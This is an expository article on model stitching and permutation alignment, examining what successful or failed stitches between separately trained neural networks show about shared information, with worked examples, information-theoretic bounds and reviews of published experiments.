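# Whether stitching and permutation alignment show that neural networks share information

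## The two procedures and the meanings of "shared information"

Model stitching and permutation alignment are two procedures for comparing separately trained neural networks. Stitching joins the early layers of one network to the late layers of another through a small trained map, and the experimenter checks whether the hybrid still does its task. Permutation alignment reorders the internal units of one network so that its weights line up with those of another. Researchers can then compare or average the two sets of weights. Researchers use both procedures to investigate whether networks that differ in their random starting weights, training data or design learn the same thing.

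Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, introduced stitching to test whether two image-recognition networks capture the same visual information. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, treated networks that stitch together well as having essentially equivalent internal representations. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, reject that inference, arguing that two networks can stitch together while representing very different information. Much of this disagreement comes from the word "information", which is used to make at least five separate claims.

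### Layers, representations and the trouble with coordinates

A feedforward neural network is a chain of functions called layers. A typical layer multiplies a list of numbers z by a matrix of weights W, adds a list of constants b, and applies a fixed nonlinear function σ to each entry of the result, for example one that replaces negative numbers with zero. In symbols, the layer computes σ(Wz + b). Each entry of the output is the activation of one unit. Training adjusts the weights and constants until the last layer's output, such as a probability for each of ten object classes, fits the labels in the training data.

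The representation of an input at a given layer is the vector of all the activations the network produces there. A layer of 512 units, for example, turns each photograph into a point in a 512-dimensional space. In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021) split a network at a chosen layer into a representation map, which takes inputs to activations, and a task map, which takes activations to outputs. Applying the representation map and then the task map is the same as running the original network.

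Feeding two networks the same photograph and subtracting one activation vector from the other does not show how similar the networks are, because the numbering of units is arbitrary. Suppose a network has a hidden layer (a layer between input and output) with two units, the first active for red things and the second for round things. A fire engine produces the activations (0.9, 0.1). If we swap the two units, together with the weights that lead into and out of them, the fire engine produces (0.1, 0.9), but the network's outputs stay the same. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, count about 10^3498 such reorderings for a modest network with three layers of 512 units. Which of these equivalent versions a training run reaches depends only on the random seed.

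Reordering units is only one way to change a layer's coordinates without changing what the network computes. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, point out that multiplying the activations X by any invertible matrix A, and the next layer's weights W by the inverse of A, changes nothing downstream, since (XA)(A⁻¹W) = XW. A coordinate that represented redness can become a blend of redness and roundness without affecting the output. If two layers have different numbers of units, their coordinates also have no one-to-one pairing. Any fair comparison therefore needs some map between the two spaces, and most arguments about stitching are about which maps to permit and how to choose among them.

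### Stitching, step by step

The procedure needs two trained networks and a dataset.

1. Freeze both networks, so that none of their weights change from here on.
2. Cut each network at a chosen layer. Keep the early layers of one, the sender, and the late layers of the other, the receiver.
3. Put a small map T, the stitching layer, between the two halves.
4. Train T and nothing else.
5. Run the stitched network on test inputs that played no part in the training, and compare its performance with that of the intact receiver.

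For an input x the stitched network computes

`receiver_late(T(sender_early(x)))`

Papers also call the sender the front, source or bottom model, and the receiver the end, target or top model. T is nearly always affine, meaning that it multiplies its input by a matrix and adds a constant vector. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2024) describes the usual arrangement, in which T applies the same affine map to every token in a transformer, or at every image position in a convolutional network. A convolutional network's representation is a stack of grids with one value per image position, so if the sender and receiver each have 64 grids, T has 64 × 64 + 64 = 4,160 trainable numbers. The map is kept this small because it should translate between the two halves without adding much computing power of its own.

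The result is usually a single number, the stitching penalty:

`penalty = loss of the stitched network − loss of the intact receiver`

The first term is defined using the best T in the permitted family, but in practice gradient training finds a good T that may not be the best. A penalty of zero means that the stitched network does as well as the receiver did alone. A positive penalty means that it does worse, and a negative penalty means that it does better, which can happen when, for example, the sender had more training data.

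Bansal and colleagues define the penalty as the loss of the hybrid minus the loss of the original, so a representation is at least as good as the receiver's own early layers when the penalty is non-positive. They write "non-negative" instead. This looks like a slip, since they use the correct sign when interpreting their results, but anyone who takes the sentence literally will read every penalty backwards.

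The penalty is useful partly because it is measured in the units of the task. If the loss is classification error and the penalty is three percentage points, replacing the receiver's early layers with the sender's (plus T) causes three more errors per hundred images. Some papers instead report relative accuracy, the stitched network's accuracy divided by the receiver's. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg, 2026) measures how closely the stitched network's class probabilities match the receiver's on each image, because two networks can have equal accuracy but err on different images.

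### Three objectives for training the stitching layer

Step 4 does not specify the objective for training T. Researchers have used three, and what a success means depends greatly on which one they chose.

Task-loss matching trains T on the true labels. It minimises the average cross-entropy (a loss that is low when the network gives high probability to the right answer) between the stitched output and the label y:

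`minimise over T: average of CE(receiver_late(T(sender_early(x))), y)`

Soft-label matching puts the intact receiver's output probabilities in place of the label:

`minimise over T: average of CE(receiver_late(T(sender_early(x))), receiver(x))`

Direct matching stops at the cut. It uses neither labels nor outputs, and fits T so that the translated activations land close to the receiver's own activations for the same input:

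`minimise over T: average of ‖T(sender_early(x)) − receiver_early(x)‖`

Suppose the intact receiver assigns a photograph of a dog 0.7 for "cat" and 0.3 for "dog". Task-loss matching trains T to make the stitched network answer "dog". Soft-label matching trains T to make the stitched network output the same 0.7 and 0.3, including the receiver's mistake. Direct matching trains T to reproduce the vector that the receiver produces at the cut for that photograph, regardless of the stitched network's final answer.

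Direct matching with an affine map is an ordinary least-squares problem, so it has an exact solution and needs no gradient training. Balogh and Jelasity compute it from 100 training images. Csiszárik and colleagues also use this solution to initialize T before training it on the task, which gave them their most stable results.

Task-loss matching uses only the frozen late layers of the receiver. The receiver's early layers, its own representation and its own answers play no part in training. A success therefore shows that some affine function of the sender's activations makes those late layers give correct answers, but not that the translated activations resemble anything the receiver would produce by itself. Direct matching has the opposite fault, because it counts errors in every coordinate, including directions that the late layers ignore. Athanasiadis and colleagues describe the two output-based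 objectives as possibly too forgiving and direct matching as possibly too harsh, which seems fair.

Papers name the two output-based objectives inconsistently. Csiszárik and colleagues call both "task loss matching", having found that results under the two correlate very highly, and they define their task loss with soft labels. Balogh and Jelasity use the term only for training on true labels. Athanasiadis and colleagues call training on true labels "hard label matching" and distinguish it from soft label training because the two can behave differently in their experiments.

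### Permutation alignment

Permutation alignment works on weights instead of activations, and uses the unit-swapping symmetry described above. Let P be a permutation matrix, which reorders the entries of a vector. Suppose one layer's weights W₁ and constants b₁ are replaced with PW₁ and Pb₁, and the next layer's weights W₂ with W₂Pᵀ. The network still computes the same function, because σ acts on each unit separately and Pᵀ undoes the reordering. Alignment searches these equivalent versions of one network for the one whose units correspond most closely to those of another, by comparing either the activations or the weights. Researchers can then average the two sets of weights and measure the loss barrier, which is the largest rise in loss above the interpolated loss of the two ends, along the straight line between them. Alignment only reorders units, so it has no counterpart to the trained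 stitching layer, whose numbers can take any value.

### Five things that "sharing information" can mean

Two hypothetical networks receive the same short films, each showing one singing bird, and both always name the species correctly. Smith and colleagues use bird classifiers like these to explain what they mean by a difference in information, and the example can be extended to the other meanings of "shared information".

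The weakest claim is that both representations carry the label. If one network classifies birds by song and another by plumage, an ideal decoder could still work out the species from either representation. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) defines two representations Z₁ and Z₂ as holding the same information about a label Y when I(Z₁; Y | Z₂) = I(Z₂; Y | Z₁) = 0. The conditional mutual information I(Z₁; Y | Z₂) is the amount that Z₁ adds to the prediction of Y when Z₂ is already known. The song and plumage networks meet this condition because each representation is enough to determine the species, so the other adds nothing. Holding the same information about the whole input is a much stricter condition. The two networks fail it if, for example, the song network's representation contains nothing about the colour of the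 bird's breast.

A second claim concerns what a limited decoder can extract. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from encrypted messages. In classical information theory, an intercepted message tells an enemy everything about the sender's plans, because unlimited computation could decrypt it. In practice it tells the enemy next to nothing. They therefore fix a family V of permitted decoders and define usable information as

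`lowest loss in V without the representation − lowest loss in V with it`

where the loss is average cross-entropy. In the bird films, suppose that there are only two species and that one network's representation has two units, each either 0 or 1, with all four combinations equally common. The bird is a robin exactly when the two units differ. Together the units settle the species. A logistic decoder, which turns a weighted sum of the units into a probability, nevertheless cannot get its average loss below that of a blind guess, so the usable information for that family is zero. If the other network has a single unit that is on for robins and off otherwise, the same decoder extracts everything. Both representations carry the label, and only one makes it available to a decoder of this kind. In stitching, the permitted decoders are the receiver's frozen late layers with any permitted T in front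 of them.

Smith and colleagues have in mind a third claim, that both networks rely on the same cues. A cue is a pattern in the input that a network bases its output on. They count two visual bird classifiers as different if one uses the bird's shape and the other its plumage, however well both perform. Ordinary films do not distinguish such networks, because the cues all indicate the same species. A film doctored to combine a robin's plumage with a blackbird's song would distinguish the song network, which would output "blackbird", from the plumage network, which would output "robin". A network can also contain information that it does not rely on. The early layers of a plumage classifier may well preserve the bird's outline, along with most other things in the picture, although the final answer never depends on it.

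Two networks can rely on the same cue and still differ in their invariances, the changes of input that leave a representation the same. If both now classify by plumage, mirroring the film from left to right might change one network's representation but not the other's, even if both still classify the bird as a robin. Athanasiadis and colleagues examine how one network processes pairs of inputs that the other represents almost identically. They stress that networks may share invariances without having interchangeable representations, and vice versa.

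The most demanding claim is that both networks use the content in the same way in later computation. Suppose two networks' representations both contain breast colour and body size. The first network's late layers decide by colour and use size only when the colour is unclear, while the second's always add up evidence from both. The networks have the same content at the cut and give the same answer on most films, but altering the part of the representation that carries size would change the second network's output far more often than the first's.

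The five claims are not strictly ordered from weakest to strongest, but a pair of networks can satisfy the first and fail all the rest, so it matters which one a writer means. Almudévar and Ortega's condition concerns the label, while Smith and colleagues' objection concerns cues, so a proof about labels and an experiment on cues cannot refute each other. Lenc and Vedaldi's phrase "the same visual information" could refer to either, which probably caused some of the later confusion.

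### Strict and loose maps

For any of these claims, a successful match is stronger evidence when the map had less freedom. The table lists the usual kinds of map from strictest to loosest, with the number of free choices each allows when the layer has 64 units in each network.

| Permitted map | Free choices | What an exact match requires |
|---|---|---|
| Identity (no map at all) | none | the same units in the same order and on the same scale |
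| Permutation | one of about 10^89 orderings | the same units in any order |
| Rotation, reflections included | 2,016 numbers | the same distances and angles between inputs |
| Affine | 4,160 numbers | each receiver unit is a weighted sum of sender units plus a constant |
| Retraining the late layers | every weight after the cut | no match with the receiver, only content from which new late layers can learn the task |

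The first four families are nested. Every permutation is a rotation in this broad sense, and every rotation is an affine map, so a looser map can achieve whatever a stricter one can. The reverse is not true, so fewer pairs of unrelated networks could pass with a stricter map, and success with one is stronger evidence. A successful permutation also shows which unit in the second network corresponds to each unit in the first, which a successful affine match does not. The affine map may also have stretched a faint direction in the sender's activations into a dominant one, or discarded most directions.

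Lenc and Vedaldi recognized from the start that if a representation is invertible, meaning that the input can be recovered from it, then a map to any other representation of that input must exist: recover the input, then run the second network. The existence of a map is therefore uninformative unless the map is simple. Even a linear map can be uninformative when data are scarce. If a layer has at least as many units as there are sample inputs, and the activation vectors are linearly independent, some linear map sends those vectors exactly onto any targets, including random noise. Kornblith and colleagues prove a related theorem that, in this regime, a similarity score unaffected by invertible linear maps cannot distinguish one full-rank representation from another. Testing the map on fresh inputs guards against overfitting, as does the practice of fitting one small map across all image positions,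 which multiplies the number of data points.

Fully retraining the late layers is too loose a test. Bansal and colleagues reject it because the retrained network can perform well whatever the quality of the sender's representation, and in their own check it could fail to distinguish a trained sender from a random one. Using no map at all is too strict, since plugging one network into another fails even when the two are identical except for the order of their units. Such a failure is therefore almost no evidence that the networks differ. Csiszárik and colleagues note from earlier work that permutations are also too strict for matching activations in most cases, and affine maps became the standard compromise.

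The most common rival to stitching, centered kernel alignment or CKA, belongs near the rotation row, although it fits no map. For each network one tabulates how similar the representations of every pair of inputs are, and CKA scores the agreement between the two tables from 0 to 1. In its linear form, with X and Y as the matrices of activations (one row per input, each column shifted to have mean zero), the score is

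`CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)`

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Rotating either representation, or rescaling it uniformly, leaves the score unchanged. Other affine maps generally change it. CKA is also symmetric and needs no labels, so it cannot register that one representation is better than another for a task. If someone appends a thousand random coordinates to a representation, CKA falls, whereas a stitching layer can simply discard them. There is a link to usable information all the same: *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) shows that several popular scores of this geometric kind equal the average similarity of what linear decoders extract, taken over a wide spread of possible decoding targets and not just the one label that a stitching experiment tests.

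The ordering in the table holds only for maps that act on the same vector. Shuffling the positions in an image representation permutes the full list of activations, so it leaves CKA unchanged, even though it destroys the spatial layout that convolutional layers depend on. The standard stitching layer applies the same affine map at each position, which allows more ways of mixing the values there than a rotation does. But it cannot undo the shuffle because, unlike a rotation of the full list of activations, it cannot move values between positions.

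## What follows mathematically from a success or a failure

The set-up of a stitching experiment alone determines which meanings of "shared information" a success could support and how much a failure could count against them.

### What an accurate stitched network shows about the label

Once training has fixed T, the stitched network's answer Ŷ depends on the photograph only through the sender's activations Z. The data processing inequality, a standard tool described in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (Scarlett and Cevher, 2019), then gives I(Y; Ŷ) ≤ I(Y; Z). This means the answer cannot contain more information about the true label Y than the sender's activations do. T can memorise the labels of its training images but not those of fresh ones, so accuracy on fresh images shows that the sender's activations carry the label.

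Fano's inequality turns the error rate into a number of bits. For K equally common classes and an error rate e,

`I(Y; Z) ≥ log₂K − h(e) − e · log₂(K − 1)`

where h(e) = −e log₂e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e). The term h(e) is the uncertainty about whether the answer is wrong, and the last term allows for the uncertainty about which other class is right when it is. With ten classes and 1% error, the label amounts to log₂10 = 3.32 bits, the two deductions are 0.08 and 0.03 bits, and the sender must hold at least 3.21 bits about the label. Scarlett and Cevher also quote a simpler form that replaces h(e) with a whole bit and K − 1 with K. That form guarantees only 2.29 bits here, so it is worth using the sharper one when errors are rare.

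| Classes | Error of the stitched network | Bits in the label | Bits the sender must hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 3.32 | 3.21 |
| 10 | 10% | 3.32 | 2.54 |
| 1,000 | 25% | 9.97 | 6.66 |

A success on a task with many classes guarantees more than a success on a task with few, even if its error rate is much higher. Almudévar and Ortega prove that if two representations hold the same information about fine labels, they also do so for any coarser labels derived from them, but the reverse does not follow. In their test on photographs with 100 classes grouped into 20, pairs of layers consistently scored higher on the coarse task.

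Fano's inequality guarantees nothing about information beyond the label. Singling out one photograph in a test set of 10,000 different photographs takes 13.3 bits, and a ten-class label provides only 3.3 of them. The other ten bits cover details such as a bird's pose and the branch it sits on. The stitched network's accuracy would be the same whether the sender kept all of these details or none of them.

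If the sender was already a good classifier, its own 1% error gives the same guarantee of 3.21 bits without any stitching. So when two networks classify the same labels accurately, a successful stitch adds no evidence that both carry the label. It can only add evidence about the form in which they carry it.

Almudévar and Ortega make a stronger claim, assuming that the receiver's late layers make the best possible use of its representation Z₂ and that T may be any function. They claim that the sender's representation Z₁ then stitches in without loss if and only if I(Z₂; Y | Z₁) = 0, meaning that Z₂ adds no information about the label Y to what Z₁ already gives. This condition is in fact sufficient but not necessary.

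The published proof infers "Z₂ adds nothing to Z₁" from "Z₁ leaves no more uncertainty than Z₂", which does not follow. The bird classifiers provide a counterexample. Suppose there are two equally common species, and that song and plumage each indicate the wrong one in 10% of films, independently of each other. Each network's representation is a single unit, which follows the song in one network and the plumage in the other. Either unit can replace the other without changing the error rate, so the penalty is zero in both directions. But the networks mostly err on different films. Song alone leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the species, whereas song and plumage together leave 0.26, so the plumage network adds 0.21 bits.

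The gap shrinks toward zero as the networks become more accurate, because Z₂ cannot add more information about the label than Z₁ is missing. With ten classes and 1% error, Fano's inequality limits the missing information to at most 0.11 bits. The theorem is therefore nearly right for good classifiers, but mostly because Z₁ leaves almost nothing about the label for Z₂ to add.

Their advice to stitch in both directions still holds despite the error. If T may be any function, a layer's input can always be stitched into its output, because T can be the layer itself. Stitching the output back into the input can fail if the layer has discarded information. Among 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 trained networks, Almudévar and Ortega found many whose relative accuracy depended heavily on the direction of stitching.

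### Why the argument needs usable information

The mutual information I(X; Z) between the whole input X and the representation Z is nearly useless for measuring the rest of the content in ordinary networks. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) considers deterministic networks with strictly increasing nonlinearities, such as tanh. It shows that I(X; Z) is infinite when the inputs vary continuously, and equal to the entropy of the dataset when the inputs are finite in number. Different inputs almost always produce different activation vectors, even if the differences are tiny, so a decoder without limits could identify the input from its activations. For a dataset of 4,096 equally likely inputs, I(X; Z) is 12 bits at practically any setting of the weights.

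*The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) extends the result to leaky ReLU, a nonlinearity that shrinks negative numbers without removing them. Plain ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, behaves slightly differently and causes its own problems. According to *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (2020), information about the label is easier to handle because it is finite and researchers can reasonably estimate it. But if the activations identify the input, they contain all the information the input has about its label, so an untrained network with random weights passes the weakest test as well as a trained one does.

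Goldfeld and colleagues fix the measure by adding a little random noise to every unit, which blurs the later decimal places. The information then depends on how far apart the network places different inputs. In their tests on handwritten digits, networks made about 50 errors each, with or without a small amount of noise.

Xu and colleagues limit the decoder instead, defining usable information as only what decoders in a permitted family V can extract. For any forecast that a decoder in V can make from some representation, V must also contain a decoder that makes that forecast every time, ignoring the representation. This condition ensures that usable information is never negative and is zero when Z and Y are independent. If V contains every function, the definition reduces to ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear predictions of a numerical Y with Gaussian errors of fixed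 size, usable information is the R² of linear regression multiplied by the total variance of Y.

Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase through computation. In the earlier example, two units differ exactly when the bird is a robin. A logistic decoder extracts no information from them about whether the bird is a robin, but it extracts all of it if an extra layer first computes the squared difference of the units. The rule that a stitching layer cannot add information therefore holds only for mutual information. T is meant to increase the information that the receiver's late layers can use.

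Usable information is also easier to estimate. Xu and colleagues prove that when log-probabilities are bounded and V has limited complexity, the error of an estimate from N samples typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. Classical mutual information has no comparable guarantee for high-dimensional data.

Almudévar and Ortega connect this to the stitching penalty. Let V contain the receiver's late layers, either fed with the receiver's own representation or preceded by any permitted T. With cross-entropy as the loss,

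`I_V(Z₂ → Y | Z₁) = max(0, stitching penalty)`

where the left side is the usable information that Z₂ adds to Z₁. The equation is exact, but it follows largely from the choice of V. Every decoder in this family reads either Z₁ or Z₂, and none combines them. In the films with unreliable cues the left side is zero, although a decoder that read both units would gain 0.21 bits. The maximum also hides negative penalties.

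A penalty of zero therefore supports a claim about usable information, for one receiver and one family of maps.

### How an affine map can pair classes in any order

The claim is weakest when little of the receiver remains after the cut. Insulla, Huang and Rosasco (2025), in *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment*, treat the extreme case, in which only a linear output layer follows the cut. Let W₁ be the sender's output weights and W₂ the receiver's. If the rows of W₂ are linearly independent, some stitching matrix T satisfies W₂T = W₁, and the stitched network reproduces the sender's answers exactly. Its lowest error is therefore the lowest that the sender's representation allows. The penalty then measures the difference in how well the two networks do the task and is no evidence that their representations are alike.

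A similar thing can happen when nonlinear layers follow the cut. Suppose the sender's activations for each of K classes cluster tightly around a class mean. Suppose also that the means are affinely independent, meaning that none lies in the flat space through the others, so no three share a line and no four share a plane. An affine map can then send the K means to any K points. The differences between the first mean and the others are linearly independent, so a matrix can send them to any chosen vectors, including the differences between the target points. Adding a constant vector then moves every mean onto its target. Ten means can be affinely independent in only nine dimensions, and typical layers have hundreds.

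Take a sender with two units whose class means are (0, 0) for robins, (1, 0) for blackbirds and (0, 1) for wrens. Suppose the receiver's late layers answer "robin" near (2, 1), "blackbird" near (0, 3) and "wren" near (−1, −1). The map

`T(u, v) = (2 − 2u − 3v, 1 + 2u − 2v)`

sends each mean to the point for its own species. Now pair them differently, with robins going to (0, 3), blackbirds to (−1, −1) and wrens to (2, 1). The map

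`T′(u, v) = (−u + 2v, 3 − 4u − 2v)`

does this just as exactly. The stitched network now calls every robin a blackbird, every blackbird a wren and every wren a robin. If an experimenter had shuffled the labels in this way before training the stitching layer, the stitched network would have scored perfectly. All six pairings are possible here, and with ten classes there are 3,628,800.

The construction works regardless of why the robins formed a cluster. The sender might have grouped them by plumage, by song, or by a watermark that one photographer left in the corner of every robin film. An accurate affine stitch by itself is therefore not evidence that two networks rely on the same cues. Researchers have since tried this on real networks, with shifted labels and with clustered noise.

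The argument covers class means, not individual inputs. T stretches the spread within each class along with the distances between classes, and the stretched clusters must fit inside the regions where the receiver gives the intended answer. The map for the correct pairing stretches distances by a factor of up to 3.70, and the map for the wrong pairing by up to 4.47. Suppose the receiver's answer stays the same within a distance of 1 from each target. If every input lies within 0.2 of its class mean, the clusters reach at most 0.74 and 0.89 from their targets, so both stitches work on every input. At a spread of 0.25 the figures are 0.93 and 1.12, and only the correct pairing is still certain to work. The wrong pairing may therefore be harder to achieve in practice, even though a map exists that achieves it for the means.

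Goldfeld and colleagues observed that same-class clusters tighten in deeper layers, so the argument is strongest for late cuts. At an early cut, the representations of robin photographs may be too scattered for their mean to be a useful summary.

Convolutional networks restrict stitching further. The usual stitching layer, a 1×1 convolution, applies the same affine map to the vector of values at every image position. With 64 values per position, that map can send at most 65 affinely independent vectors to freely chosen targets. If ten class means each cover an 8 × 8 grid of positions, there are 640 vectors, and in general no single map can send them all to freely chosen targets. If a patch of sky produces the same vector in a robin photograph and a wren photograph, the map must also send it to the same target in both. A successful stitch in the middle of a convolutional network is therefore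 harder to explain away than the two-dimensional example suggests.

Many such networks average over all positions just before the last layer, and the protection disappears there. Applying an affine map before averaging gives the same result as applying it after, so only the averaged vectors matter and the argument about class means applies in full.

### What a close match of activations guarantees

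Direct matching requires more than the right pairing of classes, because it tries to reproduce the receiver's activations input by input. Insulla and colleagues prove that a close match of this kind does lead to a good stitched network. Let R₂ be the receiver's own average squared error, and let D be the average squared distance that remains between the receiver's activations and the best linear prediction of them from the sender's. Let κ be the Lipschitz constant of the receiver's late layers, which is the most by which they can magnify the distance between two activation vectors. The bound can be written as

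`√(error of the best linear stitch) ≤ √R₂ + κ√D`

If R₂ = 0.04, D = 0.01 and κ = 1, the right side is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, so the error of the stitched network is at most 0.09. If κ = 10, the bound rises to 1.44, which rules out nothing for a single output between 0 and 1. How useful the bound is therefore depends on how sharply the late layers react to small changes, which is not usually reported for stitching experiments.

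The theorem assumes a linear stitching layer and squared error, whereas most experiments train with cross-entropy. Insulla and colleagues present the theorem as a link between stitching and kernel alignment, the family of scores that includes CKA. D is related to those scores but is a different quantity, the total variance in the receiver's activations that cannot be predicted from the sender's. A published CKA value therefore cannot be used in the formula.

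The bound also holds in only one direction, because two representations can stitch well without being aligned, as Insulla and colleagues note. In the bird example, T only needs to put each cluster somewhere the receiver answers correctly. Almudévar and Ortega found the same pattern in their trained networks. They scored how well one layer's activations reconstruct another's, and when the score was close to 1, the stitched network almost always kept more than 95% of the receiver's accuracy. But many pairs with low scores stitched just as well.

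### Why a failure proves little

A failed stitch shows that training did not find a permitted T that works with these particular late layers. The sender may lack the content, the family of maps may be too narrow, or gradient training may have missed a good map. Fano's inequality guarantees that information is present when the error is low, but it does not show that information is absent when the error is high. A failure would show that the sender lacked some label information the receiver had if T could be any function and the receiver used its own representation perfectly, but real experiments meet neither condition.

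Permutations are a very narrow family, and two units are enough to show how much they can miss. Let one network's units carry the features a and b, which are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1. Let the second network's units carry the same features rotated by 45 degrees:

`u = (a + b)/√2,  v = (b − a)/√2`

An affine map recovers the originals exactly, since a = (u − v)/√2 and b = (u + v)/√2, so a linear decoder can extract the same information from either representation. The best permutation pairs a with u and b with v, each with a correlation of 1/√2, or about 0.71. The other pairing is worse because a and v have a correlation of −0.71. Even under the best permutation, each unit shares only half its variance with its partner, although the two representations have identical content.

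In larger layers, a rotation can lower the matched correlations even further. Some rotations spread each of n features evenly over n units, so every possible pair has a correlation of magnitude 1/√n. With 64 units, no pairing can then produce matched correlations above 0.125, but an affine map still recovers everything. Two networks can therefore have identical content and a poor permutation match. The poor match does show that they divide that content differently among their units, which matters to anyone who wants to interpret single units.

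### Which changes of coordinates a network permits

A trained network cannot take on just any rotation, because the nonlinearity acts on each unit separately. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, work out which changes it does allow. For a nonlinearity σ, they collect all invertible matrices A for which some invertible matrix B satisfies

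`σ(Az) = Bσ(z) for every z`

When applying A before the nonlinearity has the same effect as applying B after it, the next layer's weights can cancel B, so the network's function stays the same.

For ReLU, the permitted matrices are exactly the permutations combined with positive rescalings of single units. Doubling a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias doubles its output, and halving its outgoing weights cancels the change. For the sigmoid, an S-shaped nonlinearity, only permutations are permitted. Without a nonlinearity, every invertible matrix is permitted.

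If we rotate by 45 degrees before applying ReLU, the next layer cannot undo the rotation for all inputs. For example, ReLU turns (0, −1) into (0, 0). If we rotate first, (0, −1) becomes (0.71, −0.71), which ReLU turns into (0.71, 0). No matrix B can send (0, 0) to (0.71, 0). Parts of a transformer do permit rotations, which affects how researchers align and average such models.

Godfrey and colleagues tested the difference on a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They applied either a random permutation with rescaling or a random rotation to one layer just before its ReLU, froze the network up to that point, and retrained the rest for 50 epochs. Accuracy fell far less after the permitted permutation and rescaling than after the rotation.

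They also prove that if two networks differ only by permitted changes, a stitching layer restricted to such changes restores full accuracy. This is a good reason to use permutation alignment on ReLU networks, since it searches among changes that leave the function unchanged. But the theorem assumes that the networks already compute the same function. It does not show that two separately trained networks differ only by permitted changes, or that two networks that stitch well must do so.

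Their stitching experiment suggests that the layers of separately trained networks partly match after reordering and rescaling. They stitched 32 pairs of networks, each about 91% accurate on CIFAR-10, and allowed the stitching map T only to reorder and rescale the grids of activations that make up a layer. At all but one of the layers they tried, the stitched networks lost less than about ten percentage points of accuracy. When T could be any affine map, the stitched networks lost almost no accuracy.

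An affine map of rank one, which squeezes the whole representation onto a single line, did much worse than the restricted map, even though it has 127 adjustable numbers for a layer of 64 grids and the restricted map has only 64 scaling factors. So reordering and rescaling capture a good part of the relation between these networks, but a real gap remains, and the units of one network are not just a reshuffled copy of the other's. Godfrey and colleagues add that their theory ignores weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights that favours some rescalings over others.

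They also examined whether single units are special by rotating a layer's activations in ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. Rotation reduced the number of units that matched a recognisable concept, but not when they removed the ReLU from the end of each block. A match between single units therefore means more in a layer that ends in a ReLU than in one without a nonlinearity, where the choice of axes is closer to arbitrary.

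### Why the best permutation is not evidence by itself

If reordering the units of one network made all its weights and constants equal to the other's, the two would compute the same function on every possible input, through the same steps. They would share their cues and invariances and use their content in the same way. Real alignments are approximate, and an alignment procedure returns a permutation whether or not the networks have anything in common. A layer with n units has finitely many orderings, so at least one must have the highest score. When the score is based on correlations between activations, finding the best ordering is a standard assignment problem that a computer can solve exactly.

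Only the quality of the fit can be evidence, and it needs a baseline for comparison. Suppose two layers of 64 units each are unrelated, and a researcher measures the correlations between their units on 100 images. Chance alone produces correlations with a magnitude of about 0.1. The best permutation maximizes the total correlation of the matched pairs, so their average is higher, roughly 0.2. With 10,000 images, that average drops to about 0.02. If the researcher chooses the permutation on one set of images and scores it on another, the average for unrelated layers is about zero.

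Some scores are well above zero even when no units match by chance. Godfrey and colleagues measured the fit after reordering and rescaling on a scale from 0 to 1. At an early layer of their CIFAR-10 networks, they found an average of 0.62, against 0.77 when they allowed rotations. Units with no overlap, whose activation vectors are at right angles, would still score 0.29. ReLU activations are never negative, so even unrelated units tend to overlap, which raises their score further. The 0.62 is therefore less impressive than it looks, and judging it properly would require the score of an unrelated pair of networks under the same procedure.

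## Experiments that stitch separately trained networks

### Exchanging layers between networks with different training data

Lenc and Vedaldi used stitching to find out which layers of a network depend on its training data. Their receiver was AlexNet, a network with five convolutional layers that sorts ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. They took early layers from three other networks of similar design. One was trained on ImageNet, one on Places, a collection of photographs of scenes, and one on a mixture of both. The stitching layer was a bank of linear filters, which they trained on ImageNet labels. The table gives the share of new photographs for which each stitched network's top prediction was wrong, compared with 43% for the intact receiver.

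| Cut at convolutional layer | ImageNet sender | Mixed sender | Places sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| 2 | 46% | 46% | 47% |
| 3 | 46% | 47% | 50% |
| 4 | 46% | 49% | 54% |
| 5 | 50% | 52% | 65% |

With no stitching layer, the error was above 99%, which is close to blind guessing.

The Places network is the most informative sender because it never learned ImageNet's classes. Even with an error of 65%, Fano's inequality guarantees that it transmits at least 2.5 of the label's 10 bits. Lenc and Vedaldi conclude from the rising error that early layers are generic and late layers more specific to the task. But the ImageNet sender also loses 7 points at the fifth layer, so the change of training data accounts for roughly 15 of the Places sender's 22 points. They compared these results with chance but not with an untrained sender, so it is unclear how much the perfect result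 at the first layer depends on training.

### "Anna Karenina" and "snowflakes"

Bansal and colleagues describe two extreme scenarios for training. In the "snowflakes" scenario, every training run produces internal representations that are incompatible with those of any other run. In the "Anna Karenina" scenario, named after Tolstoy's line that all happy families are alike, all successful networks learn roughly the same representations, and better networks learn better versions of them. If the second scenario is right, successful networks should stitch together even when their random starts or training methods differ, and a better sender should improve a weaker receiver.

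Most of their experiments used CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18, a convolutional network with shortcut connections around its blocks of layers. They put a 1×1 convolution between two blocks, with a normalisation step on either side, and trained it by task-loss matching. Enlarging the convolution to cover up to 9×9 positions hardly changed the results.

Bansal and colleagues stitched together two networks with different random starts, and at every cut they tried, the result made at most three more errors per hundred images. The same was true of narrower and wider versions of ResNet-18, a 164-layer ResNet, a five-layer convolutional network and a vision transformer. Networks trained on disjoint sets of images gave similar results. Bansal and colleagues conjecture that this "stitching connectivity" holds for nearly all pairs of networks trained in the ordinary way on the same kind of data.

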